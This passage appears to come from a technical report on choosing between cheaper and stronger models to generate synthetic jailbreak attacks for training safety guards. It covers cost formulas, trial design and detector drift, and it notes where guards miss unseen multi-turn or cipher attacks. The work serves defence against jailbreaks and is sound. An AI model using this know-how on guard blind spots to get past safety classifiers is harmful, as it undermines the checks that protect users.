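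Xu and colleagues varied only the answers, while the AgoraBench settings also included writing new problems and improving existing examples. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) studied rewriting instructions to make them harder, which is more like rewriting an attack. It argues that smaller models produce more complex and varied instructions because larger models are overconfident when predicting the next word, which narrows their output.

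This effect could be strong. Suppose a story prompt involves ten independent choices, such as the setting and the main character. A model that picks its most likely option 90% of the time for each choice will write the same story in 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰). A model that does so 70% of the time will repeat its most likely story in only about 3%. But developers don't need a weaker model to get variety, because they can adjust a predictable model's sampling settings or give it different topics.

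### Where a weak generator may fall short

There is still a case for using a more capable generator, and it is strongest where a weaker one can't produce a valid attack at all. This is most likely with specialist subjects, long conversations, other languages and rare strategies.

Generating attacks on specialist subjects requires knowledge of what realistic requests look like. ExpGuard improved on its finance, medicine and law test after a change to a larger model, which supports this, though that model wrote replies, not attacks. AgoraBench's maths results also support it, since GPT-4o recovered about three times as much of the gap as the smallest Llama. However, in Panfilov and colleagues' study, attackers' success was less closely related to technical knowledge than to social-science scores. A developer could also give a weaker model the technical material and ask it only to write the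 request.

In long conversations, small differences in reliability add up. If a generator writes each turn properly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, 60% of its ten-turn conversations will have no mistakes. At 80% per turn, only 11% will. The weaker generator needs about six times as many attempts to produce the same number of usable conversations, and the developer needs a way to recognise the good ones.

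There is some evidence that multi-turn attacks depend on a capable attacker. In the capability-gap study, Crescendo, the multi-turn strategy in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, did worse overall than two single-turn strategies given the same number of queries, although it did better on the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. This supports the first premise, but it concerns success against target models and doesn't show whether stronger conversations would train a better guard.

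The argument about other languages rests mostly on what we can expect models to know. A small model that writes fluent English may write poor Welsh, and a guard trained on its output would learn its mistakes. Translation software can turn English attacks into Welsh ones, but the results may not sound like what a Welsh speaker would write. A labeller that reads Welsh badly would add more errors. The generator comparisons by Peng and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues were not designed to test any of this, so a developer whose users write in several languages shouldn't take reassurance from their results.

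Inventing a rare attack strategy is different from imitating one. Panfilov and colleagues note that several strategies found by people, including some multi-turn ones, don't emerge naturally from automated attacks but work on many models once somebody has discovered them. A developer with a stronger generator may therefore still have to look for new strategies in real traffic or pay people to find them. But the stronger generator may be better at imitating a complicated strategy from one example. Peng and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter generator sometimes failed to do this with ciphers. A developer can test for that failure by decoding a sample of the generator's output and checking whether the harmful request is still there.

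## Choosing a generator and a data budget

A generator that can't write valid attacks of the kind a developer needs isn't worth using at any price. If two generators can write them, whether the stronger one is worth its extra cost depends on how fast the attack success rate (ASR) falls as the training set grows, how much lower it is with the stronger generator's attacks, and how much more each of those attacks costs.

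### The break-even price

Suppose a guard trained on n distinct attacks from the cheaper generator has

ASR = A × n^(−α)

where A is the ASR with one example and α sets how fast it falls. With α = 0.3, each doubling of n cuts ASR by 19%. Suppose also that the stronger generator divides ASR by g at any given n, and that each usable example from it costs r times as much. The money that buys n examples from the cheaper generator then buys n ÷ r from the stronger one, so its guard has

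ASR = (A ÷ g) × (n ÷ r)^(−α) = A × n^(−α) × (r^α ÷ g)

The last factor has to be below 1 for the stronger generator to win at equal spending, which means

r < g^(1/α)

The answer does not depend on the size of the budget, whether $100 or $100,000, as long as the curve keeps its shape.

In a hypothetical case where g = 1.67 and α = 0.3, the break-even r is about 5.5. This g corresponds to the 40% reduction that Peng and colleagues measured between their weakest and strongest generators. This α is roughly what their results would give if every doubling of the data had the same effect, which nobody has confirmed. If the stronger generator costs twice as much per usable example, the guard trained on its data has an ASR 26% lower than the guard trained on the cheaper generator's data. If it costs fifty times as much, the ASR is nearly twice as high.

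The break-even r changes quickly with both numbers:

| | g = 1.2 | g = 1.67 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (each doubling cuts ASR by 7%) | 6.2 | 170 | 9,500 |
| α = 0.2 (13%) | 2.5 | 13 | 98 |
| α = 0.3 (19%) | 1.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| α = 0.5 (29%) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

A flat curve favours the stronger generator, because the extra examples that the cheaper one could supply would do little good.

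A developer can estimate α from two training sets of different sizes:

α = ln(ASR₁ ÷ ASR₂) ÷ ln(n₂ ÷ n₁)

The training volumes compared in a trial should be far apart, because a small gap gives an imprecise estimate of α. Suppose 2,000 test attacks give an ASR of 4% for a guard trained on 250 examples and 2.6% for one trained on 1,000. Then α is 0.31, but only 80 and 52 attacks succeeded, so the 95% range runs from about 0.06 to 0.56. With g = 1.67, the break-even r could be from 2.5 to several thousand, which is too wide a range to be useful. Starting from 60 examples instead of 250 narrows the range for α to roughly 0.2 to 0.43 and the break-even r to between 3 and 14.

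### The cost of a usable example

The price list for a model gives the cost of text, not of usable attacks. Some attempts end in refusals, some drafts fail the check, and some of the rest are near-duplicates. The cost per usable example is

[G + (1 − f) × C] ÷ [(1 − f) × k × (1 − d)]

where G is the cost of one attempt, f the share of attempts the generator refuses, C the cost of checking a draft, k the share of checked drafts that pass, and d the share of those that are near-duplicates.

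*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for two open models from a July 2026 list by Groq, which hosts such models for customers. Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens, while the larger Qwen3-32B cost $0.29 and $0.59. Groq has since changed its list. Price gaps can be much wider. In 2024, Kim and colleagues recorded output prices of $0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B, $1.79 for the 405-billion-parameter version and $10 for GPT-4o.

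The table below uses July 2026 prices and assumes that each attempt uses 1,500 instruction tokens and 400 output tokens. The checking cost is based on Banerjee and colleagues' spending on a Qwen3-32B judge, which works out to $0.31 per thousand verdicts. The three percentages in each column are invented because nobody seems to have published comparable rates for writing attacks.

| For 1,000 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B |
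|---|---|---|
| Cost of generation | $0.11 | $0.67 |
| Attempts refused | 10% | 30% |
| Checked drafts that pass | 50% | 80% |
| Near-duplicates among those | 30% | 15% |
| Cost of checking | $0.28 | $0.22 |
| Usable examples | 315 | 476 |
| Cost per 1,000 usable examples | $1.23 | $1.87 |

An attempt costs 6.3 times as much with the larger model, but a usable example costs only 1.5 times as much. The break-even ratio is 5.5, so a developer who compared list prices would wrongly choose the smaller model. For these two models, g is probably smaller than 1.67, because that figure comes from a much wider range of model sizes. But even if g is 1.2, the break-even ratio is 1.8, and the larger model is still slightly more cost-effective.

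Most of the difference between 6.3 and 1.5 comes from checking, which costs the same per draft whichever model wrote it. Banerjee and colleagues, who were making training data for general assistants, spent $15.56 generating conversations and $1,052.67 judging them, with 32 verdicts on each pair of replies. One verdict per pair would have cost about $33, still twice as much as generation.

If people check the drafts, the stronger generator can be cheaper per usable example. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30. If reviewing one attack cost the same, each usable example in the table would cost about $3.70 from the small model and $1.90 from the larger one, because reviewers would spend less time on failed drafts.

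At the table's prices, the broadcaster could buy a thousand usable attacks from either model for less than two dollars, so the difference in cost hardly matters. Cost matters more for frontier models, long conversations, and models that produce a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer. A developer responding to a new jailbreak may be short of time rather than money, and the same formula then works with r measured in hours.

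### When more examples stop helping

The break-even formula assumes that every doubling of the data helps as much as the last. But a generator may stop producing new kinds of attacks, or the test may include strategies that none of its attacks resemble. In either case, ASR levels off above zero and the formula no longer holds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ASR is 1% + 20% ÷ √n with the cheaper generator and 0.6% + 20% ÷ √n with the stronger one, and that each usable example from the stronger one costs six times as much.

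| Spending, in cheaper examples | ASR, cheaper generator | ASR, stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 60,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The cheaper generator is the better choice only if the budget is small. At the bottom of the table, even unlimited spending on the cheaper generator would not bring its ASR below 1%.

Duplicates also raise the cost of each new example as the set grows. If 30% of the drafts in the first batch repeat earlier ones and 90% do in a later batch, a new example costs seven times as much in the later batch as in the first. A cheap generator can therefore lose its price advantage.

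Banerjee and colleagues saw a similar levelling off. In their experiments on training assistants to be helpful, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. For one of the three models they trained, the share of replies that a judge preferred to reference replies fell from 88% to 79% at the largest synthetic budget, $1,000. They think data quality limited the gains, since one 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic data. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with a stronger generator.

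Once more data stops helping, the developer has to improve the generator or the variety of its output, but a stronger generator may not help either. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reports that, for general training text, the gains from synthetic data eventually stop growing as the generator becomes more capable. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the 70-billion-parameter generator did consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter one on one kind of rephrased text. A second cheap generator, more topics or a newly observed attack strategy may improve the guard more than the most expensive model would.

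### Evidence from comparisons at equal cost

None of the generator comparisons for guards described earlier held spending fixed. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) held it fixed for reasoning tasks, mainly in mathematics. They had two of Google's Gemma 2 models write solutions to the same problems, kept the solutions with the right final answer, and trained three models on them. The 27-billion-parameter generator costs about three times as much to run as the 9-billion-parameter one, so they had the smaller model write three solutions per problem for every one the larger model wrote.

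At the lower of two budgets, the smaller generator solved 11% more of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and gave 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. More of its solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, but all three trained models still did better with its data, by a relative 4% to 6%. With one solution per problem from each generator, the larger generator's data was better. In the terms used above, g was greater than 1, but an r of 3 was past the break-even point.

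The team repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro on equal budgets, which at August 2024 prices bought 35 Flash solutions for each Pro solution. Training on Flash's solutions gave relative gains of 11% to 32% over training on Pro's. All three models still did better with Flash's data when it was cut to five solutions per problem, which cost a seventh as much as one Pro solution.

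These experiments relied on an answer key, and synthetic attacks don't have one. When Bansal and colleagues removed the key, the larger Gemma model's data became slightly better than the smaller one's, whether they left the solutions unfiltered or had a language model check them. Flash's data was still better than Pro's. But without filtering, five Flash solutions per problem trained two of the three models better than 35 did, perhaps because the larger set contained more wrong solutions. Results on code were also mixed. Generating many examples with a weak model therefore works best when the developer can reliably filter out its failures.

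The generators in that study also received a fixed list of problems, so the choice of topics did not depend on the generator. A developer can do much the same by giving the generator a list of strategies and harmful requests. Before training anything, the developer can then measure coverage as the share of strategy-request pairs with at least one usable attack, and diversity as the number of distinct usable attacks per pair. Bansal and colleagues found that coverage and diversity each helped. Models trained on one correct solution per problem, chosen from 30 attempts, did better than models trained on the results of a single attempt, and keeping all the correct solutions was better still.

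Later work has found cases for and against using a more capable generator. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model either on its own correct solutions or on an equal number of solutions by GPT-5.2. With one training method, the model's average score was 37.1% after training on its own solutions and 30.0% after training on GPT-5.2's. With ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were about equal. However, the study used only the 34,000 problems, out of 100,000, that the small model could solve within eight attempts, which excluded the problems where GPT-5.2 had most to add. The result may also not apply to safety classifiers, which don't have to generate text.

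In other fields, a stronger generator made a large difference. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) trained a model to prove that computer code is correct. The model solved 39% of the test tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote part of its training data, and 15% when the lighter o4-mini wrote that part. In proof writing, a weak model often can't produce a valid example at all.

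*ChartVerse* (2026), on answering questions about charts, reports that 100,000 examples from a 235-billion-parameter model trained a better student than 600,000 from a 30-billion-parameter model. If the cost per example is proportional to the generator's parameter count, the smaller dataset cost about 30% more, so we can't tell which generator would train the better student on an equal budget.

### Testing the generators on the developer's own guard

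Because the results are so mixed, a developer who expects to spend a lot of money on data should run a trial with at least two generators, testing each at several data volumes.

Suppose the broadcaster compares two generators at 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 usable attacks. It has each generator write three separate sets of 6,400 and draws the smaller sets from the larger ones, which gives 24 guards to train. At the prices worked out above, the 38,400 attacks would cost about $60, so nearly all the expense would be training and testing the guards. A cheaper version could use only the smallest and largest volumes. That would leave 12 guards to train, but it may miss a curve that flattens in between.

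The conditions have to be the same for both generators:

- Both receive the same observed attacks and the same list of requests, and the staff spend equal effort on improving each one's instructions.
- The same labeller checks all the drafts, with the same rules for removing duplicates.
- Every guard trains on the same harmless prompts and hard negatives, for the same maximum number of steps. The staff save each guard at several points and use a separate validation set to choose the best version, so that a guard with few examples isn't judged after it has memorised them.
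- The staff set every guard's threshold to the same benign refusal rate, then measure that rate again on harmless prompts they haven't used.
- Neither generator writes the test attacks, and neither does another model from the same family. People should write some of them. The test should include the strategies used in training, unseen variants of them, and strategies missing from the training data.

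The three separate sets show how much results vary by chance. Piet and colleagues trained a detector ten times on the same first month of data with different random seeds. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 4.2% of jailbreaks on average, with a margin of two percentage points. When they kept retraining the detector on new data, the variation was below a tenth of a point.

The staff should plot ASR against money spent, not against the number of examples. If one generator's guards are better at the planned budget by clearly more than the spread among its three sets, the staff should buy that generator. If the lines cross, the choice depends on the budget, and the cheaper generator may be enough for now. If the difference is too small to tell the guards apart, the staff can choose on price and convenience. It is also worth training a few guards on an equal mixture from both generators,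 since a mixture could beat either one alone. In Bansal and colleagues' study, however, mixed data was worse than the small model's data for two of the three trained models.

### Signs of a misleading result

The most common disappointment is that the guard improves only on in-distribution attacks. If ASR on fresh story prompts keeps falling while ASR on unseen variants stays level, the guard is learning the details of the training attacks, and more of the same attacks will not prepare it for a new strategy. A detector that scores very well on familiar attacks can still miss new ones. Piet and colleagues' best detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in their main test at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On two kinds of automated attack absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that obtained harmful output.

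A rise in false alarms as the training set grows is another warning sign. A threshold set on ordinary traffic can hide this, because few ordinary prompts look like attacks, so the broadcaster should also measure the share of innocent story requests that each guard blocks. If that share rises with every increase in volume, some of the "attacks" probably contain no request for a quiz answer, or the training set has too few harmless stories (hard negatives). Reading a hundred randomly chosen attacks will usually show which. The broadcaster needs a better labeller if the attacks are mislabelled, and more hard negatives if they are not.

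A flat curve is harder to interpret. If a growing share of new drafts resemble earlier ones, duplicates are the most likely cause. The staff can check by replacing half of the largest training set with an equal number of attacks from a different generator. If ASR falls, the first generator's attacks were not varied enough. If ASR doesn't change, the guard may be too small, or the judge may be wrongly counting the remaining attacks as successes. The staff should review those attacks before paying for more data.

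### Keeping money for later attacks

Any training set loses value as attackers change their methods, so it is usually a mistake to spend the whole budget at once. With α = 0.3, the second half of a large purchase cuts ASR by only 19%. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, published in April 2025, the share of jailbreaks that a fixed detector missed rose about 27-fold over nine months. These figures come from very different settings, but they suggest that the second half of the budget would often do more good if the developer saved it for attack variants that didn't exist at the time of the first purchase.

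Detectors don't have to be retrained constantly. Piet and colleagues' detector did as well on the last month of their data when retrained monthly as when retrained weekly. After an initial month of human-labelled data, retraining it on its own verdicts worked as well as retraining it on human labels. With only an initial week of human-labelled data, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when human labels were used throughout. Retraining it only on the prompts it was least sure about, to save computation, also made it worse.

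Real attackers may change faster than this. The researchers sampled about 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 exploits on one website, based on each exploit's popularity over time. The same exploits therefore appear repeatedly, which probably makes the drift look more gradual. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

For attacks that look nothing like earlier ones, the researchers tried a separate monitor that doesn't need training. It takes prompts that produced harmful replies, swaps in other harmful requests and checks whether the exploit still works. On the two unfamiliar kinds of automated attack, it caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that obtained harmful output. It is slower than a guard and acts only after the model has replied, but it can find new attacks for the generator to copy. Huang and colleagues showed in June 2026 that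 attackers can also poison the examples a generator copies.

A developer who budgets for updates should keep the test attacks and harmless prompts from the original trial. Testing each retrained guard on both the old and new attacks shows whether learning a new strategy has made it worse at detecting an earlier one. The generator comparison needs repeating only when prices change substantially or a new kind of attack appears that the current generator can't imitate.
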